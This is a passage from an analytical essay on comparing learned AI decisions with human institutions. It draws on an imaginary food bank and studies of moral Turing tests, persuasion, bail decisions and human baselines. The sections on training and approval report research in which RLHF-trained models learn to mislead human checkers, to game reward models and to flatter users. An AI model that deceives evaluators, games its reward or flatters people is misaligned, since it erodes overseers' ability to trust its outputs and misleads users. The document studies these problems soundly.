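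Verification would suit the food bank's floors, because an engineer can check before the first delivery that the software never releases expired formula. It helps less in choosing between two plans that both meet the floors, and a scoring rule fitted to thousands of answers may contain no explicit norm to inspect. Someone also has to choose the norms, and if values are constructed, that choice is itself in dispute.

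### A machine against philosophy students

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, knew of no earlier systematic trial of either test. They used five short descriptions of moral offences, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five of breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or was not wrong, and kept the answers that trained raters liked best. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first answer to each.

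The study recruited a representative sample of 299 American adults and included 286 of them in the final analysis. For each pair of answers, participants said which was more intelligent, more virtuous and so on, or that they had no preference. Only seven suspected that a machine had written any of the answers. The table gives the machine's average lead, which is the number of pairs in which a participant chose the machine's answer minus the number in which they chose the student's.

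| Quality | Machine's average lead, out of 10 pairs |
|---|---|
| Intelligent | 3.0 |
| Rational | 2.4 |
| Participant agrees with it | 2.1 |
| Trustworthy | 1.5 |
| Virtuous | 1.2 |
| Fair | 1.1 |
| Compassionate | 0.0 |

GPT-4 passed the comparative test, though its lead in virtue was much smaller than its lead in intelligence. A lead of 1.2 would mean about 5.6 pairs to 4.4 if participants always stated a preference. When the researchers revealed that a machine had written one answer in each pair, 80% of participants identified it correctly more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the test of indistinguishability, possibly because its answers were better. Allen, Varner and Zinser had feared that a machine could fail for this reason.

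The study compared explanations, not decisions. Nearly everyone agrees that armed robbery is wrong, and writing a better explanation of why doesn't make someone a better judge of hard cases. The machine's answers were also about a quarter longer (405 characters against 324), even after the researchers had limited their length. About 70% of participants later named length as a difference between the two sources, and the same share named word choice. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a reply in the same journal, attributes the preference to style.

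### A machine against a professional

Comparing a model with a stronger human adviser on harder dilemmas gives a better test. The New York University philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral problems in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared his advice with that of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4. According to Scientific American's coverage of an early version of the work, 900 online evaluators rated the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct" than his. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the magazine to treat such findings cautiously because the column's dilemmas are so difficult.

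In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out another weakness, which is that some of Dillion's dilemmas may have been old enough to be in GPT-4o's training data, along with Appiah's answers. They instead used twenty dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release, and showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style.

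With the sources hidden, participants who rated single pieces of advice on a seven-point scale found GPT-4's advice and the human advice about equally useful. Those who saw both and had to choose preferred GPT-4's in 57% of cases. The rate was 59.6% among members of the public, 51.3% among business students and 55.5% among academics and clergy with expertise in ethics. Of the three groups, only the public showed a statistically significant preference. Only eleven of the seventeen experts made direct choices, so their true rate of preference for GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 34% to 75%.

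A larger panel would narrow that range but might not make the verdict more authoritative. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned medical ethics from one professional's judgments. Its training required one definite answer to each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. A board that hires expert judges must also choose which of them to believe when they disagree.

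### Judges who know, or think they know

The main experiment by Meincke and colleagues tested what happens when people learn the source. They divided 642 people among three conditions.

| What participants saw | Share of choices for the AI |
|---|---|
| The dilemma only, with a choice of human or AI adviser | 27.4% |
| Both pieces of advice, with their sources | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, without their sources | 53.7% |

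The rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from which adviser people would like to which advice was more useful. In the last two rows, which are easier to compare, the same advice lost to Appiah's with a label and beat it without one. A learner that needed half of the votes would therefore have passed without the label and failed with it. With the food bank's margin of 55%, it would have failed either way.

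People still guess whether a person or a machine wrote an answer when the label is removed. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, collected answers to sixty scenarios from thirty people and two early OpenAI models. Some scenarios had no moral stakes, and others involved deciding whether to kill one person to save several. They then asked 153 new participants whether a person or a machine had written each answer, and whether they agreed with it. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time for the older model and 71% for the newer one. They agreed less with answers they believed came from a machine, whether or not they had guessed correctly. But in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones.

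In the hard dilemmas, the newer model was less willing than the human respondents to endorse harming one person to save others, and participants tended to disagree with answers that weighed costs against benefits. Participants who preferred the model's answers may have done so because they shared its verdicts, not because it reasoned better.

Evaluators usually hide the source so that prejudice against machines doesn't distort the comparison. But some people may have a better reason than prejudice to care who is advising them. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* suggests that social connection may be particularly important when people seek help with moral dilemmas. A pantry manager might reasonably prefer a slightly worse plan from a dispatcher she can hold accountable. A blind vote measures only the plan, so the board would have to score accountability separately,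 as it does with appeals.

All of these models, including those in the two 2026 studies, are now several generations old. Newer ones may give better advice, but they also write more persuasively, which makes a vote in their favour harder to interpret.

### Win rates in training

Developers run the same kind of comparison when they train language models. They call the result a win rate, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer the machine's output to a human's. A rate of 50% means judges have no overall preference. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it as their main measure in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for which they trained models to summarise Reddit posts. The people who wrote the posts had also written the short human summaries used for comparison.

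One of the models trained on human feedback won 61% of its comparisons with summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate those summaries, won 43%. The larger model was unlikely to beat the writers it imitated, but the smaller one learned from judges who could recognise better summaries than the writers had produced. Most people find it easier to judge a summary than to write one, and a value learner that improves on its teachers would similarly rely on people finding it easier to judge decisions than to make them. The Reddit users were unpaid, however, and the result doesn't show that the model could beat professional editors.

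As in the training of ChatGPT, a reward model scores every output. If r is the score, the probability that a judge prefers output A to output B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. Under this formula, anything that sways the judges toward a plan raises its score. Suppose food bank staff tend to vote for plans with longer explanations, and an extra 100 words are worth half a point. A plan that is half a point worse for the pantries but has an explanation 200 words longer then leads by half a point and wins 62% of the votes. A learner can add 200 words much more easily than it can find a better route, so training will tend to produce longer explanations.

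Stiennon and colleagues noticed that their models wrote longer summaries than the Reddit users did. After they adjusted for length, their larger model's win rate fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Adjustments like this help when researchers suspect a particular bias, but training may exploit a bias that nobody has thought of.

They also tested what happens when training pushes the score very high. At first, people liked the summaries better. With more training, predicted approval kept rising while people's actual approval fell, and eventually people least liked the summaries with the highest scores. This is an example of Goodhart's law, with the reward model as the proxy. The standard precautions are to penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour and to keep asking people what they think of the results.

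### Approval without quality

Asking people repeatedly keeps the predictions accurate, but people may approve of the wrong thing. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using tasks with known answers. They trained models on human approval and then gave people a few minutes to check the models' work. Training made the models' answers more convincing without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 on programming problems.

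The researchers could detect the problem because they had an answer key. If the same training had involved moral dilemmas, they would have seen only the rise in approval and might have taken it for moral improvement.

Judges also like answers that agree with them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received flattering answers became more certain that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated these answers higher in quality. If the food bank trained its learner on ratings from pantry managers, it could learn to tell each manager that her pantry was the most urgent case.

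Some faults can be seen only by comparing answers. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that language models favour inaction in moral dilemmas and tend to answer "no", even when a reworded question describes a logically identical situation. A judge who reads one "no" with good reasons may find nothing wrong with it. She would have to see the answers to both versions to notice that the wording had determined the answer. The board could test for this by giving its learner the same delivery problem in several forms before any votes.

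### When the machine argues its case

The judges in most of these studies read finished text, but a deployed learner could also talk to the people judging it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to.

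The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to defend best, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points more than they did.

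The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the practised debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims in an average conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups in the study, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

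The AI's advantage extended to actions in a further experiment, where participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Donating to a good charity may well be a better decision than keeping the money, but the AI was told to increase donations, and the result is evidence that it could do so whatever the merits of the cause.

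These were strangers in paid online chats, and the effects faded. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level indistinguishable from zero. If a food bank voted the morning after a presentation, the effect would still be near its peak.

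### What can a vote show when there are no true values?

Sometimes a person's preference is good evidence that a decision is better. A school cook knows when the kitchen is staffed and how much milk fits in the fridge. If she prefers a delivery at nine to one at noon, she has probably noticed a problem with noon. Her preference is informative because it depends on the plan, and because she would notice the problems even if nobody had explained the plan to her.

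A preference can also be part of what makes a decision better. Suppose the members of a community kitchen could receive either more fresh food or more tins, with equal nutrition and cost. If they talk it over and choose fresh food, it is better for them at least partly because they chose it. This applies most clearly when people are deciding about their own lives. When warehouse staff vote on what another town's shelter should eat, their preference counts for much less.

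Persuasion complicates both cases. People normally construct their values in conversation with others, and a charming dispatcher influences the staff too, so a learner's influence on a preference isn't enough reason to discard it. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly note that political advocacy is often selective or misleading already, so the effect of AI persuasion depends on whether it is more or less accurate than what it displaces. In their study, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

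People's approval of a learner's plan is weak evidence that the plan is good if the learner could have won approval for the opposite plan just as easily. In the 2023 study *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, the chatbot gave advice both for and against sacrificing one person to save five, and readers' judgments tended to follow whichever advice they received.

The board can put this in numbers by replacing "better" with something it could in principle observe. For example, it might call a plan sound if voters would still endorse it after a week with all the relevant facts. Suppose half of the learner's plans are sound, and voters approve 70% of the sound plans and 30% of the unsound ones. An approved plan then has a 70% chance of being sound. If the learner becomes so persuasive that voters approve 95% of the sound plans and 90% of the unsound ones, approval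 rises from 50% to 92.5%, but the chance that an approved plan is sound falls to 51%. A vote then provides almost no information about whether a plan is sound.

This definition is a choice about which preferences count, and a week of reflection may create new values as well as reveal old ones. A persuasive learner could also influence the voters' reflection, for example by choosing which facts to send them. The test therefore works best if voters have other sources of information.

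The board can reduce the problem by showing judges actions instead of arguments, as Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed. It could print the learner's plan and the dispatcher's plan in the same format, as lists of crates, destinations and times, and collect the votes before anyone explains either plan. It could also check the lists for false claims and repeat some votes a month later. But a surprising plan may be better for reasons that aren't obvious from a list, and voters who never hear those reasons will reject it. In that case, someone other than the learner could write explanations of both plans, at equal length, and the board could see whether the result changes.

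It also matters who votes. The people who receive the food can vote again after it arrives, when they know whether it was fresh and sufficient, and a good explanation will do little to change what they know. They still cannot compare it with the delivery they did not get, and they may not know what another pantry went without. But their approval deserves more weight than that of a stranger who has read a paragraph about them. This is one attraction of systems such as the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for divided groups and asks the members which they prefer.

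## Can learned decisions be compared with those of existing institutions?

When the food bank's board compares the learner with "the dispatcher", it is comparing the learner with an institution that includes a deputy, volunteers who prefer certain routes, and unwritten habits. In a few studies, researchers have compared systems that learned from people's judgments with a charity, a set of redistribution rules, human mediators or a court.

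### A charity that replayed its own records

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, closely resembles the imaginary food bank. Shops with food about to expire call the charity, a dispatcher picks a pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there. On a busy day each dispatcher handles more than 100 donations. Before the study, 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, attribute this unplanned imbalance partly to dispatchers' tendency to think of organisations they had used recently.

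The researchers built 23 models, one for each participant's views, except that one couple shared a model. The participants were donors, volunteers, and staff of the charity and of the organisations that receive the food. They answered questions about which of two possible recipients should get a donation, given facts such as the driving distance, the poverty rate in the area and the date of the last delivery. A program then fitted weights to each person's answers. Participants could also write a scoring rule by hand and choose whichever model represented them better.

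For every donation, each model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With m recipients, the one a model ranks kth gets m − k points. Suppose one model ranks the pantry first, the shelter second and the school third, and another ranks the shelter first, the school second and the pantry third. The pantry gets 2 + 0 = 2 points, the shelter 1 + 2 = 3 and the school 0 + 1 = 1, so the shelter ranks first. A human dispatcher sees the highest-scoring recipients and makes the final decision. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the same kind of vote for AI models that different people contribute, but does not test it.

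The values in these models were at least partly constructed. One staff member thought mostly about travel time when she compared pairs of recipients, because the questions reminded her of her daily work. When she wrote a scoring rule, she gave more weight to income and poverty. She chose the model based on the paired comparisons and said the other one was more idealistic. Her earlier behaviour could not have shown which model was right.

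To test the system, Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| | Dispatchers | Learned vote |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (0 = all equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share of donations going to the half of recipients that got least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
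| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The learned vote made deliveries fairer and drives shorter, although the charity had worried that fairer deliveries would mean longer drives. If only fairness and driving distance mattered, this would be close to dominance. Picking recipients at random would have spread the food even more evenly, with a Gini index of 32, but it would not have favoured poorer areas.

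However, the learner's decisions were tested only in a simulation, which excluded recipients that were closed or did not take that type of food and assumed that every other delivery would have worked. A dispatcher may have kept sending bread to the same shelter because two pantries had turned it down. The measures also favour the learner, since the models had weighed distance, poverty, income and access to food, while the dispatchers may have been pursuing aims that nobody recorded. The families who eat the food built no models, so the staff of the recipient organisations had to speak for them.

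The work also showed that the charity had no single policy. Some employees favoured mid-sized organisations and others favoured large ones, and they had not noticed this until they saw one another's models. Comparing learned decisions with those of "the institution" therefore means comparing them with an average of people who disagree, and the result may depend on who was on shift. One volunteer trusted the charity less after learning from the models that the staff gave little weight to poverty, but she still thought the combined algorithm was fair.

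### Redistribution rules that players lived under

A replay shows how the learner's choices differ from the institution's, but not which ones people would prefer after living with both. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, tested such preferences with a small economy. Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds, and each decides how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule determines each player's share. In the unequal versions, one player gets 10 coins a round and the other three get fewer.

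The researchers took three rules from political philosophy. Suppose the rich player has 10 coins and contributes 5, and each poor player has 2 coins and contributes both. The fund holds 11 coins, which grow to 17.6.

| Rule | Each player's payout depends on | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nothing, since all shares are equal | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
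| Liberal egalitarian | Share of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Each rule has a weakness. Under the strict egalitarian rule, a player who contributes one coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so people contribute less as the game goes on. The libertarian rule leaves the initial inequality in place. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the rich player in this example puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back, so she has good reason to stop contributing. If she does, everyone has less to share.

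Koster and colleagues wanted a rule that people would vote for. They recorded how thousands of people played and trained neural networks to imitate their contributions and votes. A learning system then searched for the rule that won the most votes from these virtual players. New human players tried the rule, and the researchers added the new data to the models and repeated the process.

The final rule is broadly liberal egalitarian, but it returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half their coins. Human players tried this rule and one rival for ten rounds each, then voted on which to play again for money.

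| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |

The voters had experienced the consequences of both rules, so a polished explanation could not have swayed them as it might have in the blind votes on moral advice. They also had little reason to vote strategically, because the chance of playing again under a rule equaled its share of the group's votes.

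The comparison with the rule trained on self-interested players also shows that data from real people added something a theory of rational players had missed, at least when players started with unequal numbers of coins. That rule paid out mainly to the three poor players, who were the majority, but the rich player soon stopped contributing and the poor players ended up worse off too. When all players started with the same number of coins, the two learned rules did about equally well.

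When the rich player had 10 coins and the others had 2, the learned rule got 47.4% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which is not reliably different from an even split. A board that looked only at the overall vote share of 54.5% would miss this result, and it may care most about this case because it is the most unequal.

The machine was not compared with any working institution. The human referees were 61 former players who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote they won. The machine was trained for the same objective. The referees had far less training data, but they could remember what players had done in earlier rounds, while the learned rule had no memory of them. Koster and colleagues call the referees a strong baseline because people have a lifetime of experience with fair and unfair sharing. That seems generous, since a finance ministry has economists,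 past budgets and time to think. Beating the referees therefore shows little about how a learner would compare with a ministry.

The researchers also acknowledge that a system that maximises votes under majority voting can serve most people at the expense of a few. For example, a food bank's learner could win 55% of the votes by neglecting a small shelter. They suggest adding protections for minorities to the system's objective. They reject the idea of an AI government and present the method as a way to invent policies that elected representatives could then consider.

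### Mediators and judges

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, describes the Habermas Machine, which also uses models of individual people. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several statements that might express the group's view, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks one. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

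In a direct comparison, members preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time, just enough to pass the food bank's margin of 55%. The mediators were ordinary participants, so a professional who spends weeks with a divided community might do much better. The comparison also covered only written statements. Much of a mediator's work is calming people down or noticing who has stopped talking, and a vote on the text measures little of this.

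A group's preference is a sensible measure here because the statement is supposed to be the group's own. With judges, the measure is in dispute. *Judge AI* (2025), by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an earlier experiment on 31 American federal judges. The case was a simulated appeal by a defendant convicted of war crimes. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Sympathy influenced the judges, but precedent had no noticeable effect on them. GPT-4o did the opposite, as law students had in the earlier experiment, and Posner and Saran could not get it to decide like the judges by changing its instructions.

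Someone who thinks courts should apply the law regardless of who the defendant is may conclude that the machine did better than the judges, while someone who thinks experienced judges know when the law is too blunt will conclude that it did worse. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it shows only that the machine and the judges differ. A comparative standard also needs a measure for ranking them.

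Learned decisions could also be measured against the choices of a legislature or earlier courts, rather than against the judges or public opinion. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, gave three OpenAI models 41 moral dilemmas, many about killing one person to save several, and found them much more willing than human subjects to decide by the number of lives saved. Because a judge's job is to apply such choices, even unpopular ones, the researchers also told the models which principle to follow. GPT-4 largely ignored an instruction never to trade one life for others. The newer o3-mini followed it but would not balance that principle against saving more lives when asked to. GPT-3.5 was easier to steer but often refused to decide.

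Legal systems disagree about whether killing an innocent person can be justified. Engel and colleagues contrast an American court, which accepted that it could be in extreme necessity, with Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law allowing the government to shoot down a hijacked plane. A learner that counts lives would fit the first ruling but violate the second. These models are also out of date, and a newer one might follow instructions better, but evaluators would still have to choose which court to compare it with.

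### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Choosing decisions with a clear outcome, such as bail, might avoid these disputes. A judge decides whether an arrested person goes home or stays in jail before trial, and the court later finds out whether those who went home came back for their hearings and whether they were arrested again.

But the court finds this out only for the people the judge released. Nobody learns whether someone kept in jail would have missed a hearing. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It is worst where a new decision-maker would disagree with the old one, and these cases matter most in a comparison.

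Suppose a judge sees 100 people and releases 60, of whom 12 are arrested again. An algorithm would also have released 60, including 45 of the people the judge released. Of those 45, 5 are arrested again. The judge jailed the other 15, so the records can't be used to tell how many of them would have been arrested again if released.

| Assumption about the 15 people | New arrests under the algorithm | New arrests under the judge | Apparent winner |
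|---|---|---|---|
| None would be arrested | 5 | 12 | Algorithm |
| They would behave like the average released person (20%) | 8 | 12 | Algorithm |
| The judge saw warning signs that are not in the file, and 9 would be arrested | 14 | 12 | Judge |
| All would be arrested | 20 | 12 | Judge |

An analyst who fills the gap with the average for released people will conclude that the algorithm did better than the judge. This assumes that the judge had no good reason to jail the 15, which the comparison was partly meant to test. More cases of the same kind would not help, because their records would have the same gap.

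Researchers have several partial remedies. The most cautious is to report only the range of possible outcomes. In the example, the algorithm leads to between 5 and 20 new arrests, and it performs better if fewer than 7 of the 15 would be arrested. This range doesn't show which is better, but the court can at least see what it would need to know to settle the question.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found another remedy in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which uses bail records from New York City. Some judges release many more people than others, and the courts assign cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 people out of 100 and 18 of them miss a hearing, while a strict judge releases 80 out of a similar 100 and 15 miss one. The comparison uses only these released defendants, whose outcomes are all in the records. The analyst gives the algorithm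 the lenient judge's 90 and asks it to pick 10 more to jail. If 7 of those 10 had missed a hearing, the remaining 80 include only 11 who did, compared with 15 under the strict judge.

The method can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it can't test whether the algorithm would be right to release someone whom even lenient judges jail. It also assumes that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, and that lenient judges are not unusually good or bad at using information that isn't in the case file. In a broader simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, because that is the only risk judges are supposed to consider under New York law.

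A third remedy is to run an experiment. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether an arrested person could leave on a signature or had to deposit cash bail. In randomly chosen cases, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk score. An earlier paper on the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), calls it the first field experiment of this kind.

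Randomising the advice lets researchers work out how the number of mistakes changed, even though they still can't tell what the people with cash bail would have done. The following numbers, per 100 cases, are invented.

| | Without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature, later arrested | 20 | 18 |
| Released on a signature, not arrested | 55 | 54 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 28 |

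Because chance decided which cases came with a score, both groups contain about the same number of people who would be arrested if released. The judge released 2 fewer of them with the score, and so must have set cash bail for 2 more. The judge also released 1 fewer of the people who would stay out of trouble, and so set cash bail for 1 more of them unnecessarily. In general,

change in unnecessary bail = − (change in correct releases)

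The score therefore prevented 2 mistakes and caused 1. Calculating this doesn't require knowing what any particular person with cash bail would have done, but the score must affect people only through the judge's decision. If the judge told people about the score and they behaved better as a result, the two groups would no longer be comparable.

This method doesn't work for a machine that decides alone, because no case in the trial was decided that way, so Ben-Michael and colleagues go back to ranges. These are narrow when the machine and the judge mostly agree, and wide when the machine would release many people for whom the judge set bail.

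The food bank has a milder version of the problem. It knows how much milk spoiled at the school, but not how much would have spoiled at the shelter that did not get it. Unlike a court, it can overcome this with the six-month trial on randomly chosen pantries.

### Winning on the recorded outcome

Even with every outcome on record, a learner could score better than a judge because the record omits other things the judge cares about. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias. A judge may consider whether someone has a job to lose or children at home, and may think that some crimes are far worse than others. An algorithm trained to predict missed hearings doesn't account for any of this, and it looks better partly because it is designed for only one aim.

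Suppose the judge and the algorithm both jail 20 people out of 100. Of the 80 people the judge releases, 20 miss a hearing and 1 commits a violent crime. Of the algorithm's 80, 15 miss a hearing and 3 commit a violent crime. The algorithm does 25% better on missed hearings, but the judge does better overall if one violent crime is as bad as more than 2.5 missed hearings. Almost everyone would put that figure much higher.

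Kleinberg and colleagues tested this possibility by checking several other aims. In their simulations, the algorithm could reduce every category of crime they examined, including violent crime, while also narrowing racial disparities in jailing. That is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, but they could only check aims that somebody had measured. New York's files don't record whether a release allowed a mother to keep her children, or whether people in the courtroom thought the hearing was fair.

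The missing feature in the dominance calculation caused the same problem, but there is a particular reason to expect it with institutions, which pick up duties over time, often without writing them down. The dispatcher at the food bank may also be the person who notices that a pantry's volunteer has stopped answering the phone. No column in her spreadsheet records this, so a learner could beat her on every column and the food bank would still lose something when she left. Before deciding what to measure, the board could ask her, her deputy and the pantries what she does all day. This takes little effort, and I would guess the board would find more of these duties this way than with a longer dataset.

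### The judge, the machine, or both

Most institutions that adopt such a system keep a person in charge, as the Pittsburgh charity did. This adds a third arrangement to the two compared so far, which were people deciding alone and the system deciding alone.

The Dane County trial allows all three comparisons. Its risk score uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history. The published analysis covers 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data, and one judge made the decisions, as the Harvard Gazette (2024) reports. In about a quarter of the cases, the person was arrested again.

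Seeing the score made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often but did not noticeably change the rate of mistakes. When the judge did not see the score, the judge's decision and the recommendation differed in 284 cases, and the recommendation was harsher in 195 of them. Following the score alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3, an open language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge and did worse.

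Whether harsher means worse overall depends on how bad each mistake is, so Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weight given to an unnecessary cash bail, counting a release followed by a new arrest as 1. The judge was reliably better than the score alone when the weight was at least 1.78. Below that, the data did not show which was better, and the score was not reliably better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. A longer 2024 version of the paper gives thresholds for other outcomes, 1.63 for missed hearings and 0.35 for violent crime. People who disagree about how harmful needless bail is could therefore still prefer the judge over a fairly wide range of weights.

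The researchers also looked for cases where the judge should see the score. They recommend showing it only for people with many risk factors, where doing so would lower the rate of mistakes by just one percentage point.

This seems to contradict the results from New York, but both may be right. Kleinberg's algorithm learned from a very large set of cases and was compared with a whole city's judges, good and bad. The Dane County score is a simple formula, and it was compared with one judge who may be unusually careful. Comparing the same score with a worse judge in another county might give a different result.

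*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. The combination tended to beat both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

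A likely reason is that people find it hard to tell when to defer. Suppose the food bank's learner chooses well in 90 of 100 cases and the dispatcher alone in 80. When she works with the learner, she overrules it 15 times. The learner is right in 11 of those cases, and her own choice is better in 3 of the other 4, so together they choose well in 90 − 11 + 3 = 82 cases. A board that compares the pair with the dispatcher alone will find an improvement of 2 cases, and may not notice that the learner alone would have chosen well in 8 more.

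The food bank may still want to keep the dispatcher. Unlike the learner, she can take responsibility for a plan, and she may catch an error that it would otherwise repeat at forty pantries. In that case the board should test the two together, because that is how it will use them. If the learner makes better decisions than she does, a trial of the learner alone would overstate how well the pair performs. The board would also learn little about the learner from a trial in which she ignores half of its advice. The average in the meta-analysis comes from experiments with older systems, mostly over short sessions. A dispatcher who gets feedback on her overrides for a year might learn which ones to avoid.

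### Who were the humans?

All of these results depend on the people used for comparison. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines in AI evaluations and concluded that they were generally neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support claims that a model is better than people. Several items on their checklist for designing and reporting such baselines apply directly to the studies above.

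| Test | People on the human side | Unequal conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The charity's own dispatchers, at work | Dispatchers could know things outside the database, and the learner never had to find a driver |
| Koster and colleagues | 61 former players with an hour's practice | The learned rule had far more training data, but no memory of earlier rounds |
| Posner and Saran | 31 federal judges | The judges took part in an earlier experiment, and the model answered later |
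| Ben-Michael and colleagues | One judge | The language model had a list of facts, and the judge had the person in the courtroom |

Sample size matters most when people differ from each other. The 31 judges were divided among four versions of the war crimes case, so each version went to about eight judges. If every judge were equally likely to affirm or reverse, a group of eight would still split 6 to 2 or more unevenly about 29% of the time. Decisions by a single judge, however many there are, provide evidence only about that judge. For the food bank, a fair sample would include the deputy and the weekend volunteers, in proportion to how often they make the plans.

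The people a learner is compared with should have the level of expertise that the claim implies. Beating volunteers who practised for an hour supports only the claim that the learner is better than such volunteers. How hard people try also matters, though it is easy to overlook. People who earn a flat fee for a long online task may hurry, and some of a machine's advantage over them may come from their boredom. Koster's referees had a reason to try, since their pay depended on votes. Dispatchers and judges on real working days have their jobs at stake, but they may also be tired and pressed for time.

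Whether the learner and the dispatcher should work under equal conditions depends on what the comparison is for. To find out whether the learner weighs hunger and waste better than the dispatcher does, the board should give both the same facts and the same time, and perhaps let her decide twenty cases on a quiet morning. If the board wants to know whether the food bank would be better off with the learner, it should leave her with her phone, her memory and her interruptions, since that is how she will work if she stays. The learner might decide better than she does on a busy afternoon but worse on a quiet morning. If so, hiring a second dispatcher might help as much as buying the learner, and the board should add that option to the comparison.

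## Is doing better than humans too low a bar?

Suppose the food bank's trial ends and the learner has beaten the dispatcher on both spoilage and votes. A board member could accept every figure and still object that the standard is too low, because people waste food, play favourites and sometimes do much worse. This objection includes several different worries, and fixing one may not fix another.

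### When the comparator is badly wrong

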